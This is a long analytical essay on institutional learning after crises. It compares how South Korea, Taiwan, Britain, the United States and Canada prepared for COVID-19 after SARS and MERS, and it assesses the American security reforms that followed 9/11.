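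South Korea's weakness in controlling outbreaks became clear in May 2015, when a 68-year-old man returned from the Middle East with MERS, a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of its known patients. *How lessons learned from the 2015 Middle East respiratory syndrome outbreak* (Yang, Noh and colleagues, 2021) describes the response. Doctors did not routinely ask patients about their travel, and they took nine days from the man's first symptoms to identify the disease. Investigators initially counted as close contacts only people who had touched a patient or spent at least an hour within two metres of one, so they missed many who had caught the virus. The government was slow to name the affected hospitals. MERS infected 186 people and killed 38, and 93% of the patients caught it in health care settings. As in Taiwan's 2003 SARS outbreak, emergency rooms were crowded and the division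 of responsibility was unclear.

South Korea then made changes aimed at these failures:

- **Testing.** Regulators adopted an emergency procedure for approving new diagnostic kits quickly during an outbreak.
- **Contact tracing.** The legislature amended the infectious disease law so that health officials could collect and share extensive personal data during a serious outbreak. In 2020 they used phone locations, card payments and camera footage.
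- **Staff and command.** KCDC opened an emergency operations centre that ran day and night. The number of national outbreak investigators rose from 34 in 2015 to 77 in 2020.
- **Hospitals.** The government paid for more isolation rooms and encouraged hospitals to limit visitors, who with families and caregivers had made up 38% of MERS cases.

A small test came in September 2018, when another traveller arrived with MERS. The hospital identified the disease at once, officials monitored more than 500 contacts, and nobody else caught it.

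On 17 December 2019, about two dozen KCDC specialists also held a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an emergency instead of acting it out. In the scenario, a South Korean family fell ill with an unidentified pneumonia after a trip to China. The specialists worked out how they would find the cause and test for it, and used those methods when COVID-19 arrived a few weeks later. The timing was lucky, but preparing for an unknown pathogen was more useful than rehearsing for MERS would have been, because a MERS test already existed.

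KCDC began developing a COVID-19 test on 13 January 2020, a week before South Korea's first case. Laboratories outside the national agency could test for the virus four days after that case, compared with ten days for MERS in 2015, and private laboratories joined on 7 February. Soon afterwards an outbreak in a religious sect, which accounted for 43% of all cases by June, pushed new infections to 909 in one day. Health workers traced and tested more than 10,000 possible contacts of a single member. New cases fell below ten a day by late April, without a national lockdown or closed borders. By 12 June South Korea had tested about 1.1 million samples and recorded 12,003 cases and 277 deaths, or about five deaths per million people.

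Comparing South Korea's responses to MERS in 2015 and COVID-19 in 2020 is useful because the hospitals and many of the officials were the same. The comparison is imperfect because the country's biotechnology companies had also grown, and more than a third of its early COVID-19 patients were in their twenties or thirties, which kept deaths down. But the faster testing and tracing followed directly from changes the government had made after MERS.

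### Where the preparations did not reach

Singapore's early success ended in the dormitories where about 320,000 migrant workers lived, often a dozen or more to a room. The virus spread there from late March 2020, while officials were concentrating on travellers and the wider community. By the end of the year, tests showed that 47% of dormitory residents had been infected, and they made up more than 90% of Singapore's confirmed cases. Few died, mainly because most were young. Singapore had learned from SARS to protect its hospitals, but dormitories had not been important in that outbreak.

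Hong Kong's failure came later and led to many more deaths. The city kept the virus out so well that it recorded only 213 deaths in the first two years. Many older people saw little danger and feared the vaccine's side effects, and most of those over 80 were still unvaccinated when the Omicron variant arrived around the start of 2022. More than 9,000 people died within a few months, the great majority of them over 60 and most not fully vaccinated. Hong Kong had prepared to contain a virus as it had in 2003, when containment made the disease disappear. Containing COVID-19 could only give the city time to vaccinate people, and it failed to use much of that time. Taiwan had a milder version of the same problem, and its death toll rose from 12 in May 2021 to more than 17,000 by 2023.

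China is the clearest example of a country fixing the wrong part of a failure. After SARS it built an online system that let any hospital report an unusual infection to the national authorities without going through local officials. In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, but local officials wanted to control what went into the system, and the early cases did not go through it as intended. National disease control officials learned of the outbreak largely from notices that leaked online on 30 December. Police reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues, and the government did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January.

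The new system removed the technical cause of delay but not the political one, since local officials still had more to fear from announcing bad news than from hiding it. In February 2020 Schwartz, who eight years earlier had praised China's handling of SARS, wrote in The Diplomat (2020) that the Communist Party had not learned the lessons of SARS "as well as we initially thought". China later suppressed the virus at home with severe lockdowns, which showed that it could still mobilize people, but prompt disclosure would have helped the rest of the world more.

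### What Taiwan had kept and cut by 2026

Taiwan's rules remain in force. The government dissolved the COVID-19 command centre in May 2023, as is normal once an emergency ends, and the law still allows it to activate another. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) had placed Nipah virus in Category 5 although nobody had caught it in Taiwan, so officials were still willing to classify a disease before it arrived. The health ministry has also been drafting amendments to the disease control law based on its experience of COVID-19.

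The record on money and staff is mixed. Kao and colleagues reported in 2017 that the government had reduced funds for the hospital network even though equipment needed replacing after fourteen years. In 2014 it had cut the number of regional responding hospitals from 22 to six, leaving local health bureaus to fund others. This was partly deliberate streamlining, because ordinary hospitals had become better at handling infections, and partly a result of tight national budgets. The network was no smaller after COVID-19. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *2024 Taiwan Health and Welfare Report* (2024) lists 142 isolation hospitals in 2023, up from 134 in the 2017 account, and six regional hospitals with 102 isolation beds between them. The regional hospital for Taipei is the successor to Hoping Hospital. In February 2026 Taiwan CDC (2026) published the names of that year's regional commanders.

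Taiwan still practises its outbreak response. The ministry reported drills, training and inspections of isolation wards in 2023, and said it was still managing the stock of protective equipment. More recently, according to Taiwan News, Taiwan CDC designated three hospitals as centres for dangerous new pathogens and held a first drill with a simulated infected traveller. Other governments in the region have also continued to reorganize their public health agencies. South Korea made KCDC a more independent agency in September 2020, and Singapore combined its infectious disease work in a new Communicable Diseases Agency in April 2025.

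Taiwan did very well against the early spread of COVID-19 and less well once it had to vaccinate older people and live with the virus. Its hospitals still have outbreaks, as they did during SARS in 2003. In January 2021 a doctor at Taoyuan General Hospital caught COVID-19 from a patient, starting an outbreak that infected 21 people and took 44 days to control. In December 2024 a traveller with measles set off another hospital outbreak, with more than 26 cases. Taiwan CDC traced over 1,000 contacts and monitored them into January. By comparison, an outbreak at one hospital in 2003 spread to eight others.

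## Why Britain, the United States and Canada were unprepared after SARS

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a new ranking of countries by readiness for epidemics, placed the United States first, Britain second and Canada fifth. A year later the United States and Britain had suffered some of the world's heaviest losses from COVID-19. Canada had done better than either but far worse than Taiwan or South Korea.

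SARS reached all three countries in 2003, but only Canada had deaths. It lost 43 people, held inquiries and created a national public health agency, yet in 2020 it was still short of masks and slow to see the danger. The United States had 27 probable cases and Britain four. Perhaps those two countries were unprepared because they had little to remember, but that would not explain why Canada was unprepared too.

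### Did countries that had SARS react faster?

Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared countries that had SARS in 2003 with those that did not. They first looked at Google searches from 20 to 31 January 2020, when the outbreak in Wuhan was in the news but few other places had any cases. Google scores interest in a search term from 0 to 100, and the average score for "coronavirus" across 178 countries and territories was about 9. The score was 13 points higher in places that had SARS cases in 2003, and 19 points higher in places that had SARS deaths. These estimates allow for income, population, continent, trade with China and the few early COVID-19 cases, and exclude mainland China.

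Ru and colleagues then studied government responses in 142 countries up to 10 May. For six measures, including school closures and travel bans, they estimated how much a rise in cases increased the chance that a government would impose the strictest version. For all six, rising cases had a stronger effect in countries that had SARS deaths. When they compared countries that had any SARS cases with the rest, the difference was clear for only four. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the percentages in the working paper come from dividing one hazard ratio by another, which does not measure the gap between the two groups.

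The published version, *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021), adds that early attention to the virus was associated with larger stock market falls in countries with SARS experience, and that people there followed distancing rules more closely. Investors in those countries may have remembered the 2003 outbreak, though some also had more to lose from a slump in China.

The main difficulty is deciding which countries count as having experienced SARS. Britain and the United States both do if a single case is enough. If the test is a death, only ten places outside mainland China qualify, and only three of them, Canada, France and South Africa, are outside Asia. France and South Africa had one death each. Ru and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded Asia, but one death seventeen years earlier is unlikely to have changed how France responded to COVID-19. Air travellers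 also spread SARS to countries that received many passengers from Asia, and those countries had good reason to watch Wuhan in January 2020 regardless of their experience with SARS.

*How previous epidemics enable timelier COVID-19 responses* (Tsuei, 2020) tested a theory of organizational memory, which holds that institutions store what they learn in their staff, procedures and culture and retrieve it when a similar problem appears. The study used the dates of 846 first policies, such as the first travel restriction or the first distancing rule, in 178 health systems. On average, these policies came 54 days after 5 January 2020, when the WHO announced the outbreak. Health systems that had seen at least one case of SARS, MERS, Ebola or swine flu in the previous twenty years acted about 6 to 10 days sooner. If cases double every three or four days, a government that acts a week earlier faces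 about a quarter as many infections.

The theory also predicts that large and recent epidemics leave the strongest memories, but Tsuei found no sign of either effect. The test of recency was weak because it could include only the health systems that had been through an earlier epidemic, about 52 of them. The main result is also fragile, since the head start remained statistically significant only for distancing and travel rules after swine flu was excluded. Tsuei also points out that countries with past epidemics may simply have become quicker at reporting their policies to the WHO.

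Studies of deaths disagree, probably because they define experience differently. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 80 countries to find combinations of conditions associated with many or few years of life lost by early January 2021. Past experience of SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola did not reliably protect a country. Britain, Spain and Sweden lost many years of life despite counting as experienced, while Japan lost few despite counting as inexperienced. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) measured experience by the number of SARS cases instead of a simple yes or no. Across 99 countries, those with more SARS cases in 2003 tended to have fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths in 2020, after allowing for some twenty other national characteristics.

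Together, the two results suggest that countries change after a serious outbreak but not after a few imported cases. But only five places had more than 100 SARS cases, and all except Canada are in Asia, so statistical methods can do little to separate the memory of SARS from everything else that Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong have in common. For instance, none of these studies measured how readily people wore masks before 2020. Adjusting for mask-wearing might not help, since SARS was one reason people in Hong Kong wore masks.

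Trust and state capacity are also possible explanations. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted them for things governments could not quickly change, such as age, altitude and season. The geographic and economic factors in this adjustment left about 60% of the variation in infection rates unexplained. The paper then compared the adjusted results with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society. Scores for pandemic preparedness, including the index that the United States had topped, had no meaningful relationship with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government, and lower still where they trusted one another. If trust caused the difference, raising every country at least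 to Denmark's level of trust between people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%. It is far from certain that trust was the cause, because countries with little trust also tend to have more corruption and inequality, and the paper tested each measure separately.

Bollyky and colleagues measured "previous exposure" to coronaviruses by counting the bat species in each country that can carry them, so they did not test the memory of SARS. Their finding about preparedness scores suggests that an index can record laboratories, laws and plans without capturing whether a government will use them in time. Britain had a more basic problem, because none of its plans covered a large outbreak of a new coronavirus.

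### Britain's two scenarios

In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) explains why Britain was unprepared. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and the report covers the country's preparations before 2020. British officials assessed the risk of infectious disease with two "reasonable worst-case scenarios". In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while a new infectious disease would infect about 2,000 people and kill 200. COVID-19 was a new infectious disease, and by June 2023 officials had counted more than 225,000 deaths involving it in Britain.

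Officials based the smaller scenario on data from SARS. The expert committee that advised them in 2013 had called such an outbreak likely, but warned that nobody could yet estimate its impact. The health department still used SARS as its only model, which implied that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. Britain had therefore drawn the wrong lesson from SARS, treating the containment of one coronavirus as evidence about the next.

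The influenza plan was no better suited to COVID-19, for the opposite reason. Britain's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did. It aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks. It mentioned hand washing and staying at home when ill, but not compulsory lockdowns or suppressing an epidemic. Hallett points out that officials who called the country well prepared meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not prevent them.

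Planners assumed that basic contact tracing would stop a small outbreak of a new disease, and that nothing would stop influenza. Neither scenario covered a disease that could kill hundreds of thousands of people but that testing, tracing and quarantine could slow. Britain had a programme for dangerous infections that included tracing and isolation, but it ran separately from pandemic planning, and nobody had worked out how to expand it. Officials said they could adapt the influenza strategy to other diseases, under the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything", but the government virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

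Britain had done less planning for even the small scenario than officials believed. From 2008 to 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan but never received one. The inquiry obtained only one health agency's interim plan from 2003 and another agency's internal MERS plan from 2014.

Some people had seen parts of the problem. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu in 2010, worried that officials would treat a worst-case scenario as a prediction. Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention, and raised the issue twice more in 2014. Katharine Hammond, who ran the civil emergencies secretariat from 2016, told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic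 scenarios.

Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest predictable threat, and that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully ready for an epidemic of this size from an unknown virus. But she argues that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, and that officials should have considered one. This criticism seems fair, because officials could have planned to expand testing and tracing without predicting COVID-19, and such a plan would have helped against several other diseases.

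### What the 2016 exercises revealed

In February 2016, British health officials held Exercise Alice, a tabletop exercise about a MERS outbreak, less than a year after South Korea had one. The participants identified much of what Britain would lack in 2020. They asked for a comparison of quarantine and self-isolation for people exposed to the virus, better arrangements for protective equipment, and a briefing on South Korea's outbreak that would consider screening travellers. The exercise had little effect on national planning, and the public did not see the report until 2021.

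Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 900 people from government, the health service and local emergency services responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, when the virus was already widespread, so participants practised handling mass illness and death rather than stopping the spread. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not meet the demands of a severe pandemic. It was particularly worried about social care, where thousands of people would die in 2020.

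The government started work on the 22 lessons from Cygnus in 2017, but it later moved many of the staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without an agreement. By June 2020 it had fully dealt with only eight of the lessons. Donahue and Tuohy's incident managers were familiar with this pattern of starting on lessons and not finishing. Finishing the list would have helped hospitals and care homes, but most of the lessons concerned influenza, and acting on them would not have given Britain a testing system.

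In October 2021, two House of Commons committees similarly found in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* that Britain had planned too narrowly around influenza and had not learned from SARS, MERS and Ebola. They wrote that in the first weeks, ministers and scientific advisers accepted that the virus would spread through the population and tried only to slow it. On 12 March 2020 Britain stopped testing most people outside hospitals because it had too few tests. The committees ranked the early decisions on lockdown and social distancing among the country's worst public health failures.

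Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, told the committees that British infectious disease experts had not really believed that another SARS would get from Asia to Britain, which she called a form of British exceptionalism. Officials also doubted that the public would tolerate strict rules for long. This untested belief fitted the 2011 strategy, which relied on voluntary compliance. When the lockdown came on 23 March, most people obeyed it. The government's attempt to avoid measures that seemed too intrusive for Britain led to a national lockdown, which South Korea had managed without.

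### American plans, exercises and stockpile

The United States also planned mainly for influenza, but its plans were better than Britain's. In 2005, with bird flu spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, most of it for vaccines and antiviral drugs. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidance on slowing a pandemic by closing schools, cancelling gatherings and keeping infected households at home, measures that British planners had largely left out. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, White House staff wrote a 69-page guide to the decisions a president would face in an outbreak, which listed new coronaviruses among the threats.

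American officials also knew where these plans were weak. Between January and August 2019 the federal health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with twelve states that simulated travellers bringing a new influenza virus home from China. In the scenario 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, states that did not know how to get supplies, and too little domestic capacity to make protective equipment and medicines. The first American COVID-19 case appeared three months later, which left little time to fix these problems, but several of them were years old.

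The US Strategic National Stockpile sent out tens of millions of N95 respirators, masks that filter out most airborne particles, during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the government never replaced most of them. The stockpile's managers had a limited budget and spent much of it on drugs and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and other possible weapons. In March 2020 health officials estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion respirators in a severe pandemic year, and the stockpile held about 1% of that number.

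Funding for staff also declined. US federal grants for state and local health emergency preparedness fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before allowing for inflation. *Lessons from COVID-19 on the role of the state and the market* (2020) reports that funding for SARS vaccines and antibody tests ended as soon as the outbreak subsided, although some of those tests could also detect the virus that causes COVID-19. A team in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials in 2016 but could not find funding for them.

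*How Shared Memory Has Shaped the COVID-19 Response*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, blames the slow American start on leaders who gave pandemics a low priority. There is some truth in this. In 2018 the Trump administration dissolved the White House office for global health security and moved its staff to other teams, and in early 2020 it made little use of the guide its predecessor left. But the stockpile and the grants had been shrinking under presidents of both parties.

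The most damaging early failure was in testing, and it had little to do with money or influenza. The CDC designed a test in January, but the kits it sent to state laboratories were faulty. Other laboratories could have made their own tests, but the emergency declaration required them to get approval first from the Food and Drug Administration, which did not relax this rule until 29 February. By then, private laboratories in South Korea had been testing for three weeks. The United States had some of the best laboratories in the world, but it had not been through anything like South Korea's MERS outbreak, which had shown officials there that they needed a fast way to approve tests.

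### Canada remembered SARS and still lost ground

Canada had a SARS outbreak centred on Toronto, where the disease spread through hospitals. A national committee led by David Naylor, a physician and medical dean, reported within months. In 2004 the government followed its advice and created the Public Health Agency of Canada, with a chief public health officer. A separate Ontario inquiry led by the judge Archie Campbell urged officials to protect health workers without waiting for scientific certainty about how a disease spreads.

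The agency and its legal powers still existed in 2020, but much of what it was supposed to maintain had weakened. Canada had an early-warning service, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, whose analysts searched news reports around the world for signs of outbreaks. It detected early signs of SARS in China in late 2002, and it sent out more than 1,500 alerts in the decade before 2019. Managers then began requiring senior approval for each alert and moved analysts to other work, and the alerts stopped in May 2019.

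Despite this damage, the network's analysts still noticed the Wuhan outbreak around the turn of the year and told officials about it in their daily reports. But the agency kept rating the risk to Canadians as low until the middle of March. In March 2021 the auditor general found that the agency's method of assessing risk did not consider how likely an outbreak was to become a pandemic. The agency had also failed to settle how the provinces would share health data with it, a problem Naylor's committee had complained about after SARS.

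Canada's respirator stockpiles decayed without anyone deciding to give up the protection they provided. After SARS, Ontario bought about 55 million N95 respirators, then let them expire without replacing most of them. In 2019 the federal government closed a warehouse in Regina and threw away two million respirators that had expired five years earlier. An internal audit had warned of problems with the federal stockpile in 2010.

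APF Canada's *First Responders* (2022), a comparison of Canada with seven Asia-Pacific countries, offers another explanation for Canada's unpreparedness. SARS in Canada stayed largely inside hospitals and clinics, so the government got little practice for an epidemic that affected the whole society. This helps to explain why so many of the early COVID-19 deaths were in long-term care homes, which had not become a priority after SARS. But it cannot be the main reason Canada was unprepared, because most of Taiwan's later SARS infections and nearly all of South Korea's MERS infections also happened in health care settings, and both countries prepared for spread outside them.

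Canada may still have gained something from SARS. By June 2021 it had recorded fewer than half as many COVID-19 deaths per person as the United States, and Ru and colleagues cite Naylor's view that the experience of 2003 had helped a great deal. The differences within Canada are harder to square with that view. Ontario had nearly all of the country's SARS deaths and British Columbia had only a few cases, yet by the end of June 2020 Ontario had about five times as many COVID-19 deaths per person. British Columbia's chief health officer, Bonnie Henry, had helped to run Toronto's response to SARS. One official cannot explain such a large gap, and luck and the state of the care homes also mattered, but her move is consistent with Tsuei's theory that much of an organization's memory stays with individuals, who can take it with them when they leave.

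### Weighing the explanations

The lack of direct loss from SARS probably made complacency easier in Britain and the United States. It does not explain why Canada, which did suffer losses, was unprepared, and it did not determine how other countries fared against COVID-19. Australia and New Zealand had seven SARS cases between them and no deaths, yet by the end of 2020 COVID-19 had killed only 909 people in Australia and 25 in New Zealand, according to Chang and colleagues.

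Budget cuts are the best explanation for the missing masks in Canada and the United States. They explain less about why governments acted late, since it costs little to rate a risk as high or to let private laboratories use their own tests. Taiwan's stockpile was also small, but its government acted early enough to make up for it.

In Britain, false reassurance from SARS did more harm than a shortage of money. Officials had concluded from SARS that outbreaks of new coronaviruses stay small, so they had not prepared to test and trace on a large scale. Doubts about Asian methods made this worse in February and March 2020, when Britain still had time to copy those methods. However, the evidence for these doubts comes mostly from what British officials said afterwards, when it was convenient to blame a shared mistake.

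All three countries relied on influenza plans, but this did not make failure inevitable. New Zealand had an influenza plan too, and APF Canada notes that the 2019 index had faulted the country for having too few epidemiologists and for not testing its readiness with exercises. In March 2020 its government saw that the plan did not fit the disease, closed the border and tried to eliminate the virus. It was helped by being remote and by getting its first case a month after the United States. Britain abandoned its influenza plan in the same month, but by then the virus was spreading widely and the country could not test enough people to find it.

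## The American security reorganization after 9/11

The American government that let its respirator stockpile run down after 2009 had spent most of the 2000s reorganizing to counter terrorism. On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed 2,977 people. Congress responded with the largest reorganization of the federal government since the 1940s, and most of what it created was still operating 25 years later. It is harder to say whether the country learned the right things, partly because Congress made many of these changes before the main inquiry began.

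### What the inquiry found

Five Republicans and five Democrats served on the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, known as the 9/11 Commission. In July 2004 it reported failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It thought the failure of imagination mattered most, because leaders had not understood how dangerous al-Qaeda was. It also concluded that nothing the government did between 1998 and 2001 had even delayed the plot.

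Several agencies had information about the plot before the attacks. By early 2000 the CIA knew that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not get them onto a watchlist until late August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters about extremists training at flight schools. In August other agents arrested a suspicious flight student in Minnesota, but nobody connected the arrest to the Phoenix warning.

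Border and airport checks also failed. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), a bipartisan scorecard published for the 25th anniversary, repeats the Commission's estimate that border officials might have intercepted as many as 15 of the 19 hijackers. An airport computer system selected more than half of the hijackers for extra screening, but this covered only their checked luggage. Airlines had also trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, which made sense when hijackers wanted to land and negotiate.

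### What Congress built, and when

President Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, about six weeks after the attacks. It expanded the government's surveillance powers and made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, signed on 19 November, created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), replaced the private guards at most airports with federal screeners, and required stronger cockpit doors and explosives screening for all checked luggage. Stewart Verdery, then a Senate lawyer, recalls that Congress also passed a victims' fund and an airline insurance programme within about 90 days, and that members mostly sought consensus. His account appears in a collection by CNSI (2026), a group of former security officials.

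The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took longer to create. Congress approved it in November 2002, and it opened in March 2003 with 22 existing agencies, including the TSA, the Coast Guard and the border services. The FBI and the CIA, which had held the most important clues about the attacks, stayed outside it.

Only the reorganization of intelligence followed from the Commission's findings. Before then, the director of central intelligence ran the CIA, managed the other intelligence agencies and advised the president. The Commission thought these three jobs were too much for one person. In December 2004, five months after it reported, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which gave the last two to a new Director of National Intelligence. The act also made the National Counterterrorism Center permanent, four months after Bush had created it by executive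 order. The center brings together analysts from different agencies and combines what the government knows about international terrorism. It can assign tasks to other agencies but cannot direct their operations.

The Commission also advised against creating a new domestic intelligence agency, judging that it would need staff and sources the FBI already had and would make information sharing harder. The FBI instead built up its own intelligence branch. John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, told Congress in 2026 that this was a major change for an organization that had mainly investigated crimes after they happened.

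### What Congress would not change

The former commissioners continued to track whether their 41 recommendations were carried out. In December 2005 they issued a report card with five Fs, twelve Ds and a single A-minus. One F was for the failure to provide emergency services with extra radio frequencies. Police and firefighters had been unable to talk to one another at the World Trade Center, but Congress did not set aside the frequencies until 2012. In 2011 a group led by the Commission's two chairmen listed nine recommendations as unfinished.

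The House Intelligence Committee reviewed the recommendations on intelligence and border checks again in 2026:

| Recommendation | What had happened by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national counterterrorism centre | Created in 2004 and still operating |
| One head for all the intelligence agencies | Created in 2004, with limited control over their budgets |
| Publish the total spent on national intelligence | Required by law since 2007 |
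| Biometric checks on foreign travellers | Mostly complete on arrival, unfinished on departure |
| Move the CIA's paramilitary operations to the Pentagon | Never adopted, because both agencies objected |
| Merge the two intelligence committees, or let each control funding | Never adopted |

The Commission cared a great deal about reforming congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism, which it had called "dysfunctional". Authorizing committees decide what an agency may do, and separate appropriations committees decide how much money it gets. The intelligence committees authorize programmes but do not fund them, so agencies have less reason to listen to them. The Commission wanted either a single joint committee for both chambers or one committee in each chamber with both powers. Either change would have taken authority from sitting members.

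Congress made smaller changes instead. In 2004 the Senate ended the eight-year limit on service on its intelligence committee so that members could build expertise. It also provided for an appropriations subcommittee on intelligence, which it has never set up. In 2007 the House created a panel of members from its intelligence and appropriations committees, then disbanded it four years later. Since then, three members of the appropriations committee have been able to attend the intelligence committee's hearings.

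Congressional oversight of DHS became more fragmented, although the 9/11 Commission had recommended consolidating it. The Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the department in 2004. By 2021 there were more than 100, according to Brookings, which wrote that Congress had reformed "everyone except itself". Brookings also called this the Commission's only recommendation still not carried out, but at least two others also remain undone. The CIA still has its paramilitary operations, and officials still cannot reliably tell whether a foreign visitor has left the country.

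The 2026 scorecard is the most thorough of the three on intelligence, but the people who wrote it have a stake in its conclusions. They oversee the agencies they grade, and they support proposals that would give their own committee more influence over funding. Their criticism of the agencies is therefore more persuasive than their case for strengthening the committee.

### How the system held up

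The reorganization has done very well on the first test of durability, whether the rules remain in force. Lawfare's *25th Anniversary of 9/11*, a series of essays by legal specialists, observes that much of the legal structure is still in place, including the 2001 authorization for military force, which presidents have used to justify operations in several countries.

Funding and staffing also lasted for two decades. DHS began with about 180,000 employees, and Jeh Johnson, who ran it from 2013 to 2017, recalls leading 230,000. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was supposed to have several hundred staff but soon had many more. Three witnesses with national security experience told the House Intelligence Committee in May 2026 that the office had grown too large.

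The third test is whether people still exercise the capability. Airport screeners and intelligence analysts do so every day, but daily practice has not always kept them good at it. In covert tests whose results reached the press in 2015, investigators got fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In another round in 2017, screeners reportedly still missed most of the items. The investigators knew the system's weaknesses better than most terrorists would, and the tests did not measure how many attackers the checkpoints deter. Still, screeners who miss 95% of test weapons cannot have stopped many determined attackers.

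By 2013, the TSA had spent about $900 million on a programme that trained officers to spot terrorists by their behaviour. The government's auditors reported that year that people can detect deception from such signs only slightly better than chance, if at all. Lawfare (2022) reports that DHS also skipped its 2018 strategy review, although the law requires it to review its whole strategy every four years.

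Two attacks in late 2009 tested the reorganized system. In November, Nidal Hasan, an army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Hasan had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, but not every agency that needed this information had it. On Christmas Day, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, but his bomb failed to explode properly and passengers overpowered him. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center both had access to the relevant intelligence about him, but their analysts did not search all the available databases and failed to put the information together.

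The Detroit plot was the more troubling of the two, because Congress had created the centre to make such connections. The case suggests that sharing information is of limited use when nobody has the time or the duty to follow up a particular name. In 2012 the government gave the centre more access to other agencies' databases and let it keep the data for longer. The House Intelligence Committee now considers the centre effective, but it reports with concern that agencies have recently been writing more assessments that only their own leaders can see.

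Individuals continued to carry out attacks. In the worst, a gunman inspired by jihadist groups killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. New America, a think tank, counted 107 people killed by jihadist attackers in the United States in the twenty years after 9/11. The Commission had warned that no government could stop every attack. People who act alone also leave fewer of the communications and travel records that the new system was designed to find. According to *America built a fortress after 9/11* (Lachter, 2026), the FBI now regards lone attackers radicalized online as the greatest terrorist threat.

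### Why the absence of a second 9/11 is weak evidence

Defenders of the reforms usually begin by noting that no attack like 9/11 has happened since. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, called this a "towering achievement" at the May 2026 hearing and gave the Commission's recommendations much of the credit. But in testimony summarized as *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, he warned against treating that record as proof that the security system is infallible.

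Attacks on the scale of 9/11 may have been very rare even without the reforms. Suppose that without them, such attacks would have happened at random, once every 50 years on average. The chance of 25 years without one would then be exp(-25/50), or about 61%. If the reforms halved the risk, the chance would rise to 78%. Twenty-five years without an attack are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the reforms halved the risk as if they did nothing.

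The record is much more informative for anyone who expected frequent attacks. If attacks came every five years on average, the chance of going 25 years without one would be less than 1%. Many officials in 2001 feared attacks at about this rate, so either the response prevented several or the officials had misjudged the danger. Byman (2026), in *Misunderstanding 9/11*, argues that they misjudged it. Terrorism specialists treated 9/11 as the first of a series of increasingly deadly attacks, when it was an exceptional event. Bombers and gunmen later struck Madrid, London, Paris and other European cities, but none of these attacks was nearly as deadly, and terrorists never obtained nuclear or biological weapons.

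Even if the response did prevent attacks, the new agencies were only part of it. American forces drove al-Qaeda out of its bases in Afghanistan and killed many of its leaders, and foreign police arrested many others. The House Intelligence Committee accepts that there are explanations besides the reforms, including luck, alert citizens and help from other countries.

Individual plots are better evidence, because we can sometimes see who stopped them. In September 2009 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, noticed an email from somebody in the United States to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan. It told the FBI, which identified Najibullah Zazi and broke up a plan to bomb the New York subway. This case strongly supports surveillance and information sharing. But people outside the American security agencies detected other plots. British investigators uncovered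 the 2006 plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives, Saudi intelligence warned of the bombs hidden in printer cartridges in 2010, and street vendors in Times Square noticed a smoking car whose bomb had failed.

The public record probably omits some of the agencies' successes, since they have good reasons to keep successful operations secret. It may also exaggerate others, because in some of the plots that the FBI announced, its own informants had supplied the fake bomb or encouraged the suspect, who might never have acted without them.

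### What the money bought, and what it cost

The defenders' strongest case is the locked and reinforced cockpit door, which makes it very hard to repeat the method of 9/11 even if screeners miss a weapon. Passengers also changed their behaviour, without any agency having to teach them. Those on the fourth hijacked plane did so within the hour, fighting back once they learned by phone what had happened to the other planes. Passengers helped to subdue a man with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and Abdulmutallab eight years later.

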